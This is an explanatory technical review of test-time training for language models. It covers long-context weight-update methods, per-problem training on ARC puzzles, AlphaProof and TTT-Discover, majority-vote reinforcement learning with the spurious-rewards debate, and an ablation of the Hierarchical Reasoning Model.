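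On an H100, TTT-E2E also processed a 128,000-token prompt 2.7 times as fast as the transformer with full attention. Its time per token doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Experiments with 760-million-parameter models show how much the choice of inner loss contributes. Their context is 8,000 tokens, which fits within the window, so the baseline is identical to full attention.

| Version | Loss |
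|---|---|
| Sliding window, no updates | 2.827 |
| KV binding, as in LaCT | 2.818 |
| KV binding with a simpler output rule | 2.819 |
| Next-token loss, small memories in every block | 2.806 |
| TTT-E2E: next-token loss, full-size MLPs in a quarter of the blocks | 2.805 |

Tandon and colleagues treat a difference of 0.001 as noise, so the only step between KV binding and TTT-E2E that clearly helps is the switch to the next-token loss. The final step still has practical value, because it makes the memory five times as large and halves the time needed to read a prompt. The total gain of 0.022 amounts to about 2 per cent in perplexity. (The paper's text puts the gain over full attention at 0.018.)

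These results don't show whether the lead would survive in a model of current commercial size. It shrank as models grew to 760 million parameters and as the training data grew to 48 billion tokens. After that it stayed roughly level, apart from a slight further decline with model size that the researchers expect to disappear. Gated DeltaNet followed the same pattern. One of the researchers' explanations is that transformers do badly with too little training, which would mean the early lead partly reflects a weak baseline. The lead is also sensitive to details such as the tokenizer. Switching from the Llama 2 tokenizer to the Llama 3 tokenizer widened it by about 0.01 at 3 billion parameters, which is large compared with the effects being measured.

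### A lead that begins before the first update

TTT-E2E has a lower loss than full attention at every position in the context, but most of its advantage comes from the early tokens. Near the end, the two losses are nearly equal. Part of the advantage appears in the first 1,000 tokens, before the inner loop has taken a step. Up to that point, both models perform the same computation and differ only in their weights.

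Tandon and colleagues attribute this to the different demands on the two sets of weights. A frozen model's weights have to work for every position in a long text, while the starting weights of TTT-E2E have to work only for the first batch, because the updates will supply other weights for the rest. That leaves more of the model's capacity for doing well on the first batch.

The explanation is plausible, and it applies the old argument for local learning within a single document, but the paper doesn't test it separately. The length of the lead fits the explanation reasonably well. The lead has almost gone by token 32,000 in models fine-tuned for 32,000 tokens, but it extends over the longer text in models fine-tuned for 128,000.

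So the lower average loss at 128,000 tokens doesn't show that TTT-E2E uses distant text better than full attention does. Better evidence that the updates help comes from the end of such a text, where the model nearly matches full attention with a fixed amount of compute per token. The window alone, without the updates, gives the worst average loss of any design.

### Planted strings and other costs

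On the easiest of RULER's planted-string tests, which asks for a pass key, the 3-billion-parameter models got the following share right:

| Context | Part of the text inside the window | Sliding window | TTT-E2E | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 16,000 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| 32,000 | 25% | 0.26 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 64,000 | 12.5% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
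| 128,000 | 6.25% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

The scores of both the sliding-window model and TTT-E2E closely follow the chance that the string falls inside the window. On the other two tasks, which require recalling a number and a long random identifier, TTT-E2E scored 0.05 and 0.03 at 128,000 tokens, while full attention scored 0.86 and 0.64. The updates evidently did not help TTT-E2E recall strings that had left the window.

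Tandon and colleagues regard this as inherent in compression. They compare their model to a student who has forgotten the first word of a lecture but kept the intuition. A random string barely helps predict the rest of a book, so next-token training does little to help the model reproduce the string later. This is a reasonable tradeoff for a novel but a poor one for a contract, where a single clause may decide the case without helping to predict any other sentence.

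The training recipe may be partly to blame. LaCT also did no better than its window in this comparison, with scores of 0.22 to 0.27 at 32,000 tokens, although it found 48 per cent of planted facts at that length in Zhang and colleagues' own experiments. Some full attention helps too. A model with one full-attention layer after every five windowed ones scored 0.69 on the pass key at 64,000 tokens, though only 0.21 at 128,000. (The mathematical limits on what a fixed-size state can recall are a separate matter.)

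TTT-E2E also slows training on short contexts. On an H200, a training step took 3.4 times as long as with full attention at 8,000 tokens of context. At 128,000 tokens it was 1.2 times as fast, but developers do most of their pre-training on short contexts. The method needs gradients of gradients, which the fastest available attention code doesn't support. To save memory, the software also discards intermediate results and recalculates them later, which takes more time as texts get longer. Custom code could save some of this time. A developer could also train an ordinary transformer first and add the updates near the end, but Tandon and colleagues left both remedies for later work.

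### Continual learning or architecture design

Tandon and colleagues present TTT-E2E as a solution to a continual learning problem and give architecture a minor role. They think the popularity of KV binding has led people to believe that TTT for long texts is about memorising associations and designing replacement layers.

The TTT-E2E paper's main evidence is a control experiment. It used the modified network, with its second MLPs, but set the batch size to 8,000 tokens, the whole context, so that no update could affect a prediction. The loss was 2.825, compared with 2.827 for the standard transformer. With updates every 1,000 tokens, the modified network's loss was 2.805. The changes to the layers therefore account for about 0.002 of the improvement and the updates for about 0.020.

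This control separates the effect of the network from the effect of the learning inside it, which many studies of new layers don't do. But it covers only 8,000 tokens, a length at which the window is equivalent to full attention. The speed at 128,000 tokens depends on using a window instead of full attention, which is an architectural choice, though a familiar one. Tandon and colleagues also grant that one can describe the whole network as a recurrent model with one very large recurrent layer. Still, TTT-E2E consists of standard transformer parts, so learning during use doesn't require new kinds of layer.

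The "continual learning" half of the claim is less well supported. The model starts every text from the same $W_0$, and no experiment tests whether it retains what it learned from one book when it reads the next.

The basic inner loop also predates TTT-E2E. In 2022, Kevin Clark and colleagues added an MLP to the end of a transformer and trained that MLP during use on the next-token loss of each chunk. Perplexity fell, but the model still had to do all the computation of full attention. Tandon and colleagues found that spreading the updated MLPs among the attention layers was critical for keeping the gain in larger models.

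### Adding updates to a finished transformer

Two methods from 2026 start from released models instead of training new ones. Both replace the loss of the whole network with a target inside each MLP that takes less compute.

The matrix that *In-Place Test-Time Training* updates is the last one in an MLP block, which turns a vector of activations $z_t$ into the block's output. After each chunk of text, it changes as follows:

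$$W \leftarrow W + \eta \sum_{t\,\in\,\text{chunk}} v_t\, z_t^\top$$

The target $v_t$ is a learned mixture of the embeddings of nearby tokens, including later ones in the same chunk. This target distinguishes the method from KV binding. Because it can contain the next token, reading "Ottoline Brandreth" ties "Ottoline" to "Brandreth". A target made only from the current token's embedding would tie "Ottoline" to itself, which doesn't help predict the surname. The paper proves a version of this advantage for the case where the embeddings of different tokens are nearly perpendicular. The updates form a running sum, as in linear attention, but are added to a matrix that already holds pre-trained knowledge. As with other running sums, chips can calculate the updates for many chunks in parallel. Chunks of 512 to 1,024 tokens worked best.

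Calling this a drop-in method is slightly generous, since the model needs further training to use the updates. Qwen3-4B received about 35 billion tokens of it. The researchers gave the baseline the same further training without updates, which makes the comparison fair. The table shows average scores on RULER:

| Model | Context | Without updates | With In-Place TTT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64,000 | 74.3 | 78.7 |
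| Qwen3-4B | 128,000 | 74.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256,000 | 41.7 | 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64,000 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64,000 | 67.9 | 70.6 |

At 4,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B scored slightly lower with updates (96.1) than without them (96.6). The researchers also trained models with 4 billion parameters from scratch on 120 billion tokens. At 8,000 tokens, In-Place TTT raised the RULER score of a sliding-window model from 9.9 to 26.8 and that of a full-attention model from 38.1 to 43.8. Updates can therefore help a sliding-window model on tests that involve retrieval, although TTT-E2E's updates did not. Even with updates, the sliding-window model scored well below the full-attention model without them.

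TTT-NTP, by Ouyang and colleagues, changes the same matrix but pairs $z_t$ with the model's internal state at the next position. After the model reads the prompt, the method makes one larger change to the matrix by finding the best fit to these pairs over at most the last 8,192 tokens. It restores the original weights after each answer.

They reran In-Place TTT for comparison, with much less further training than its developers had used. These are average RULER scores over contexts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens:

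| Model | Further training (tokens) | Released model | Further training only | In-Place TTT | TTT-NTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.4 billion | 55.8 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 59.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.1 billion | 70.6 | 62.9 | 62.2 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2 billion | 81.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.2 billion | 68.6 | 68.9 | 66.9 | 71.4 |

In-Place TTT performs worse than the released model every time. For the three larger models, however, most of the decline came from the further training, and the updates made little difference. The models were trained on at most 2 billion tokens instead of 35 billion, so they may not have learned to use the updates, and this doesn't refute the original result. It does show that the benefit depends heavily on the training that precedes it.

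The table also doesn't show that the new target is responsible for TTT-NTP's lead, because TTT-NTP uses a different update at the end of the prompt. A separate test on Qwen3-4B changed only the target. At 16,000 tokens, using the next position's state as the target scored 82.4, while using mixtures of several positions scored between 68.9 and 73.3. The form of the final update matters just as much. When Ouyang and colleagues replaced the best fit with a simple sum of products, the average score of Llama-3.1-8B fell to 12.6.

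TTT-NTP probably does not work by storing facts in the weights. At 32,000 tokens, the final fit covers only the last quarter of the prompt, yet Llama-3.1-8B's score at that length rose by 7.5 points. The model can still access everything earlier through full attention, and the update may simply help it use what attention finds better.

TTT-NTP raised Llama's accuracy from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent and Mistral's from 26.5 to 30.2 per cent on 215 multiple-choice questions about real long documents, which were cut to fit 32,000 tokens. That is about 12 more correct answers for Llama and 8 more for Mistral. Average scores on tests of general knowledge and common sense changed by less than 1 point in each of the four models.

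Both retrofits keep the released model's full attention, so they don't reduce the computation it needs to run on long texts. They preserve the recall that attention provides and are meant to improve on it. TTT-E2E does reduce the computation, but it loses exact recall.

### Writing only what the question needs

RULER consists largely of artificial tasks, and In-Place TTT did less well on long conversations. *Select-TTT* tested the method with 500 questions about chat histories of around 115,000 tokens each. Accuracy rose from 33.4 to 33.6 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B and fell from 27.2 to 25.4 per cent with Qwen3-4B.

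The proposed explanation is that every chunk changes the weights with equal strength, so updates from small talk outweigh those from the few passages that contain the answer. An experiment with Llama supports this explanation. The test data include labels for the passages that contain each answer, and strengthening the updates from those passages raised accuracy from 33.6 to 37.8 per cent. Strengthening the updates from the other passages lowered accuracy from 34.8 to 29.6 per cent.

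In practice nobody marks the relevant passages in advance, so *Select-TTT* estimates relevance from the model itself, by checking how much probability its internal state in each chunk assigns to the words of the question. Relevant chunks then get larger updates and the rest smaller ones, with the average unchanged. Accuracy rose to 37.4 per cent for Llama and 28.8 per cent for Qwen. The estimate is rough, because with chunks of 2,048 tokens the top-ranked chunk contained the answer only 20 per cent of the time. The method also needs the question before it updates the weights. Each new question about the same history therefore requires a new set of updates, which makes the method more like rereading the history for a specific purpose than like a memory that builds up over time.

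### An update after every token

All these methods update only after hundreds or thousands of tokens. *GradLev* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes a way to take a gradient step on the next-token loss after every token while still training in parallel.

If $x_i$ is the input to an updated layer and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output, then the total change to the weights before token $t$ is

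$$\Delta W_t = -\sum_{i<t} \eta_i\, g_i\, x_i^\top$$

A chip could compute this sum for all positions in parallel if every $g_i$ were known in advance. But each $g_i$ depends on the weights at that position, which depend on all the earlier updates. GradLev trains a second network to estimate these gradients. The main model uses the estimates to calculate its weights and predictions at every position, then backpropagates to find the gradients those weights actually produce. The difference between the estimated and actual gradients is used to train the second network. If the estimates are exactly right, the result is identical to updating token by token. After training, GradLev discards the second network, and the model takes a real gradient step after each token. ParaTTT also starts from estimated gradients, but it improves them by repeated calculation.

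Liu and Liu tested the method on models with about 300 million parameters and a context of 1,024 tokens, and updated only the final MLP. After 29.5 billion training tokens, the loss was 2.5707 with GradLev, 2.5726 with an update every 256 tokens, and 2.5733 with no updates. Average accuracy on eight standard tests was 50.99, 50.81 and 50.77 per cent, respectively, and the confidence intervals for GradLev's advantage include zero. Because of its second network, GradLev also needed more computation to train than the other two models. Liu and Liu call the study preliminary. Updating one small MLP over 1,024 tokens gives a model little opportunity to learn, so the experiment can't establish whether finer updates would help a model like TTT-E2E on a whole book.

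## Training an ordinary transformer on one problem: puzzles, proofs and open research questions

Test-time training can also target a single hard problem instead of a long text. Researchers take a trained transformer, build training data from the problem, update some of the weights, let the model answer, and then usually discard the updates. The architecture stays the same, and most of these models have had no outer loop to prepare them for the updates. The main difficulty is finding something to train on when the answer is unknown. Published systems have used worked examples, a proof checker, a numerical score, and majority votes among the model's own answers.

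### Puzzles with a few worked examples

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, consists of puzzles with coloured grids. Each puzzle shows two to seven pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has two attempts to apply that rule to a new grid, and one wrong cell makes an attempt fail.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, first fine-tuned Llama models on synthetic puzzles of this kind. They then did the following for each test puzzle:

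1. They hid one of the example pairs and turned it into an exercise, in which the model had to predict the hidden output from the remaining pairs. A puzzle with three pairs gives three such exercises.
2. They made more exercises by flipping, rotating and recolouring the grids and by changing the order of the pairs, up to 250 per puzzle.
3. They trained a small adapter on the exercises with a method called LoRA, which leaves each original weight matrix $W$ alone and adds a product of two thin matrices, so that the model uses $W + BA$. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million.
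4. The adapted model solved several transformed versions of the real puzzle. The researchers reversed the transformations, kept the three most common answers for each one, and then submitted the two most common answers overall.
5. The next puzzle started from the original model with a new adapter.

The exercises have the same form as the real task, so the training improves the model's in-context learning instead of replacing it. This turned out to matter. On 80 puzzles, test-time training raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters about sixfold. When the researchers trained it on each pair separately, without showing the other pairs, it solved 11 fewer puzzles, a drop of 38 per cent. Leaving out the flips, rotations and recolourings cost 16 puzzles, and using one adapter for all 80 puzzles cost 7. (The paper gives the rise as 5 to 29 per cent, but a loss of 11 puzzles is 38 per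 cent only if 29 is the number of puzzles solved.)

On the full public set of 400 puzzles, the score of a model with 8 billion parameters rose from 18.3 to 47.1 per cent, although part of that gain may come from the voting. The same procedure brought another team's fine-tuned model to 53.0 per cent. Adding a system that writes programs to solve the puzzles raised that to 61.9 per cent according to the paper's text, or 62.8 according to its table, slightly above the average person's 60.2. The combined system scored only 47.5 per cent on a set of puzzles that ARC's organisers keep hidden.

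Akyürek and colleagues also tested test-time training on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 language tasks, with ten worked examples per task. Accuracy rose from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. The largest gains came on tasks with a clear structure, such as matching brackets, but accuracy fell from 85.7 to 80.4 per cent on evaluating logical expressions, which takes several steps of calculation. A few gradient updates on final answers may not teach a model to do the intermediate steps.

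The method takes little compute. In *Product of Experts with LLMs* (2025), a similar ARC system averaged 51 seconds of test-time training per puzzle on a consumer graphics card, or less than six hours for 400 puzzles. The fine-tuning beforehand took 98 hours on an H100.

Test-time training gave small models a large lead over some much bigger ones. The reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 scored about 21 per cent on the public puzzles, less than half the score of the 8-billion-parameter model with test-time training. But OpenAI's o3, which also writes out long reasoning before it answers, scored 82.8 per cent. Akyürek and colleagues list these scores without saying how much computing each took, so the list doesn't show which approach would score higher with the same amount.

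### ARC scores in 2026

The original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, has little room left for improvement. In results verified by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 per cent at $0.52 per puzzle, and Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 per cent in July 2026. Two people scored 97 and 98 per cent on the private puzzles, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

ARC-AGI-2 has harder puzzles, though at least two untrained people solved each one. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent at $0.20 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that competition entries run under strict computing limits, so this score doesn't measure what the largest commercial models can do.

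ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When it came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. In September, ARC Prize reported 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the standard software that connects models to the test, and 99.9 per cent with software that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the context. ARC Prize uses the lower figure to compare Astra with other models.

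The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the same model can gain from better handling of its context. There is no public evidence that any of these leading systems updates its weights during the test, but outsiders can't rule it out from the scores. The clearest cases of per-problem training are research systems. Among ARC Prize's 2025 paper awards, second place went to SOAR, which fine-tunes a language model on the records of its own search for solutions and reached 52 per cent on ARC-AGI-1. (Third place went to CompressARC, a small network trained from scratch on a single puzzle.)

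### Easier versions of one theorem

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts, a transformer with 3 billion parameters that suggests proof steps and estimates how much work remains, and a tree search that tries the suggestions. The researchers trained the transformer by reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems.

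A proof checker is a reliable source of rewards, but a model has nothing to learn from until it finds a proof. AlphaProof therefore trains on easier related problems. A Gemini language model writes these variants, which include special cases, generalisations and intermediate results that might help. For a claim about all whole numbers, one variant might cover only the even ones. Promising variants become the basis for more, over up to 15 rounds, which produces hundreds of thousands for each problem.

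AlphaProof next tries to prove or disprove the variants along with the original problem. Lean checks the attempts, and the network trains on the successful ones. As it learns to prove more of the variants, it may pick up techniques that the original also needs. Training stops once AlphaProof has proved the original problem.

Hubert and colleagues compared this with giving the tree search more time. A TPU day is one Google chip running for a day. The last two columns show the percentage of problems solved from past International Mathematical Olympiads and from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

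| Method | Computing per problem | Olympiad | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search only | 12 TPU hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time training | 50 TPU days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time training | 500 TPU days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The budgets are too different for the table to show that training beats search. Even the smaller training budget is 100 times the larger search budget. Between 2 minutes and 12 hours, search gained 4 to 5 points for each tenfold increase in computing. At that rate, it would have reached about 56 per cent on the Olympiad problems and 53 per cent on the Putnam problems with 500 TPU days, only 2 or 3 points below test-time training, though it might well have levelled off before then. Hubert and colleagues say that test-time training often solves problems that more search can't, but confirming this would require a search with the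 same budget.

At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of test-time training on each. Only five human contestants solved the hardest of the three. AlphaProof failed on the other two problems, both in combinatorics. A separate system solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 out of 42, equal to a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems into Lean by hand.

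### Searching for one record-breaking solution

Solutions to some open research problems can be scored, for example by the running time of a program or the tightness of a mathematical bound. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses that score as the reward for reinforcement learning on a single problem. Its method, TTT-Discover, starts from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight transformer from OpenAI. Yu Sun, who led the work on TTT layers and TTT-E2E, is a co-author.

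At each of 50 steps, TTT-Discover picks eight starting points from the solutions it has found so far, and the model makes 64 new attempts from each. Each attempt is some reasoning followed by code. A program scores the results, and one gradient step updates a LoRA adapter. A full run makes 25,600 attempts and costs about $500, or 2 cents per attempt.

Ordinary reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward, which suits a model that many people will use. A researcher who wants to beat a record needs only one outstanding solution, and the other 25,599 attempts can be useless. TTT-Discover therefore maximises

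$$J_\beta(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]\Big]$$

where $s$ is the starting solution, $a$ is an attempt, $R$ is its score and $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of each attempt under the current weights. The exponential makes high scores count for much more than average ones. Apart from a term that keeps the model close to its original version, each attempt affects the weights in proportion to

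$$\frac{e^{\beta R(s,a)}}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R(s,a)}\big]} - 1$$

Suppose three attempts score 1, 2 and 3. Reinforcement learning on the average reward would weight the updates to their probabilities by $-1$, 0 and $+1$. With $\beta = 2$, the weights become $-0.95$, $-0.65$ and $+1.60$, so training also makes the middle attempt less likely. A large $\beta$ makes early training unstable, while a small one gives almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements are tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts $\beta$ for each starting solution.

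It chooses the starting solutions by a rule adapted from game-playing programs, which ranks each one by

$$Q(s) + c\,P(s)\,\frac{\sqrt{1+T}}{1+n(s)}$$

$Q(s)$ is the best score that any attempt starting from $s$ has reached, and $P(s)$ is higher for solutions that themselves score well. $n(s)$ counts how often the method has already built on $s$, and $T$ is the sum of these counts over all solutions. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the second term, which makes the method more likely to choose solutions it has rarely built on.

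The following table compares TTT-Discover with the previous record and with 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without updates.

| Problem | Better | Previous best | Independent attempts | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem | Lower | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
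| Matrix routine on an H100 (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| Programming contest, geometry | Higher | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
| Programming contest, scheduling | Higher | 848,373,282 | 772,429,752 | 848,414,228 |
| Removing noise from single-cell data | Higher | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report every problem they tried, which makes the results easier to trust. TTT-Discover missed the record for the second inequality, matched the best known solutions for packing circles into a square, and did no better than the top human entry on another GPU routine. Some of its records were set by very small margins, such as 65 points out of 567,000 in the geometry contest. On the Erdős problem, the model's independent attempts without training also beat the previous record, so part of that improvement came from the model itself.

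The gain on the matrix routine is much larger, and experiments on that routine show which parts of the method contributed. The best human entry took 1,371 microseconds.

| Starting point for each attempt | Weight updates | Best time (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | None | 5,352 |
| From scratch | TTT-Discover's objective | 5,274 |
| Earlier solutions | None | 2,061 |
| Earlier solutions | Average reward | 1,986 |
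| Earlier solutions | TTT-Discover's objective | 1,203 |

Building on earlier solutions gave the largest improvement and needed no weight updates. Updates achieved almost nothing without earlier solutions to build on, and very little when they aimed at the average reward. But training with the new objective while building on earlier solutions beat the human record, which search with frozen weights did not. This is the best available comparison between training and making more attempts, although it covers only one problem. Both methods made the same number of attempts, but training used somewhat more computing because of the updates.

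On the single-cell data, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, only slightly better than the 0.70 that OpenEvolve scored with the same number of attempts. OpenEvolve is a search program that repeatedly prompts a frozen model with its earlier solutions. Its long prompts left too little room for many of the answers, which may have lowered its score.

The paper's expert reviewers are careful about what the records mean. Organisers of the GPU competition warn that the matrix routine's low-precision numbers could cause instability in full workloads. The biologist Eric Sun points out that a better score for removing noise doesn't necessarily lead to new biological insights.

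TTT-Discover needs a score that rises gradually. If a problem can only be solved or unsolved, every attempt gets the same reward until one succeeds. AlphaProof's variants are meant to overcome this difficulty. Training on the score alone can also narrow the search. *CURIO* (2026), a follow-up that adds a reward for curiosity, reports that TTT-Discover's programs for the Erdős and circle-packing problems were less varied than its own at every stage of training.

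### Learning from majority votes

For most questions there are no worked examples, and no program can check the answer. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, use the model's own agreement with itself as the reward. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), samples 64 answers to each question and treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. (Hubert and colleagues use the same abbreviation for AlphaProof's training, which doesn't rely on votes.)

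TTRL trains a model on all the questions in a benchmark together, without their answers, so it adapts the model to a set of problems instead of a single one. The table shows accuracy before and after training for two sets of competition mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
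| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Zuo and colleagues found that trained models could outperform the original model's majority vote, even though training starts with that vote as its target. This is possible because a model's votes improve as the model does, and later training uses the better votes.

The same feedback can make errors worse. If the most common answer is wrong, training rewards it and its share of the vote grows, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. That paper proposes checking candidate answers with an external tool before the vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the correct answer isn't always the most common one, especially on complex reasoning tasks. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels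 in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites cases of collapse and says researchers still lack a formal account of when the votes are reliable.

### When random rewards work almost as well

The large gains for Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have little to do with the quality of the votes. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the same model with several kinds of reward, including some that were random or wrong. Shao and colleagues report these gains on MATH-500:

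| Reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Correct format only | 13.8 |

The majority vote did only 5.7 points better than random rewards, and even correct answers did only 7.7 points better, so most of the improvement must have come from something other than information about which answers were right. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, notes that random rewards helped Llama and OLMo2 models little or made them worse, and that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems.

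*Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, a rule in the training algorithm that limits how much one update can change the probability of an answer. The limit works unevenly, so even random rewards can strengthen a model's existing habits. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is reasoning in code, which tends to help it with mathematics. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this account and argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are.

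Another possibility is that the model had seen the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 per cent of each, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the model on a new set of calculations that it couldn't have seen. Training with correct rewards steadily improved its performance on this set, but training with random rewards was unstable. This is strong evidence that contamination matters for MATH-500, though it doesn't exclude the other explanations.

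*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that random rewards can bring out abilities a model already has but doesn't reliably use. In one experiment, an OLMo-2 model trained with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, even though the rewards carried no information in either case. The same pattern appeared in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

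Low baselines can also exaggerate the gains. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardised results for the same models, and found discrepancies. If a poor prompt or wrongly formatted answers lower a model's starting score, training can raise the score without teaching the model any mathematics. TTRL's results for Llama are less open to these doubts than those for Qwen. But to show that a model learns from the votes themselves, researchers would also need to train a copy with random rewards and test both versions on problems written after the model's release.

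## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and other small challengers: what the architecture contributed

The random-reward experiments show how easily researchers can credit the wrong part of a method. Claims for new architectures run the same risk, because a new architecture usually comes with new data, a new training procedure and a new way of choosing answers. The best-examined case is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) from Sapient Intelligence, a laboratory in Singapore. With 27 million parameters and no pre-training on text, it solved 40.3 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, while OpenAI's o3-mini-high solved 34.5 per cent. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) attributed this result to the model's brain-inspired architecture.

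### Two modules at different speeds

HRM has a fast module $f_L$ and a slow module $f_H$, each with its own hidden state. For an input $x$, they update their states as follows:

$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L + z_H + x), \qquad z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H + z_L)$$

The fast module runs twice, then the slow module runs once, and this round happens twice per pass. Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as a planner and the fast one as working out the details. Each module is a four-layer transformer, so HRM rearranges transformer blocks rather than replacing them.

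The model produces an answer after each pass and can then start another from the hidden states it has just reached, up to a total of 16 passes. A learned signal determines when to stop. During training, every pass ends with a comparison against the correct answer and an update to the weights. Each pass consists of six module runs of four layers each, so 16 passes perform 384 layers of computation with a network that stores only eight layers.

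HRM's training data include the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers used for scoring. When HRM solves a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, not the examples. The label selects a vector learned during training, so HRM can't be used on a puzzle whose label wasn't in the training data. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count about 449 million numbers in the table of these vectors, 16 times as many as in the network itself. The usual figure of 27 million parameters excludes this table.

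### What ARC Prize found when it changed one part at a time

Wang and colleagues' own baseline was a transformer of the same size, which scored 21.0 per cent. It lacked both the hierarchy and the mechanism for repeated passes, so the comparison couldn't separate their effects.

ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports a more careful test. ARC Prize first ran HRM on 100 puzzles from its semi-private set, which isn't available online. HRM scored 32 per cent on those puzzles and 2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. The drop from the public score to 32 per cent was larger than usual, but a model that had merely overfitted the public puzzles could have fallen to 10 per cent or less.

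ARC Prize then replaced HRM's two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the pipeline. Without tuning, the transformer came within about 5 points of HRM, and with a single pass the two performed equally well. HRM does more computation with the same number of parameters, which may explain part of the gap. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2025) similarly reports that HRM performs about as well with only its fast module.

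Other changes had larger effects on the public-set score:

| Change to HRM | Effect |
|---|---|
| Two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Eight passes instead of one | Score doubles |
| 300 transformed copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost none |
| 30 transformed copies instead of 1,000 | Within 4 per cent of the maximum |
| Training only on examples from the evaluation puzzles | Falls from 41 to 31 per cent |

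The extra passes helped mainly during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes but run with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained with one. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites this analysis as showing that repeated passes raised accuracy from 19 to 39 per cent, while the hierarchy raised it from 35.7 to 39.0. The original transformer baseline scored 21.0 per cent, close to the 19 per cent achieved without repeated passes, which suggests that it did worse mainly because it lacked them.

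Training on examples from the puzzles it would face explains most of HRM's remaining performance. With no other training data, HRM kept three quarters of its score (last row of the table). ARC Prize therefore considers this approach a form of test-time training without pre-training, in which gradient descent stores a solution to each puzzle in the weights. Akyürek and colleagues did something similar with a pre-trained transformer, one puzzle at a time.

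### A smaller recursive model and a plain transformer

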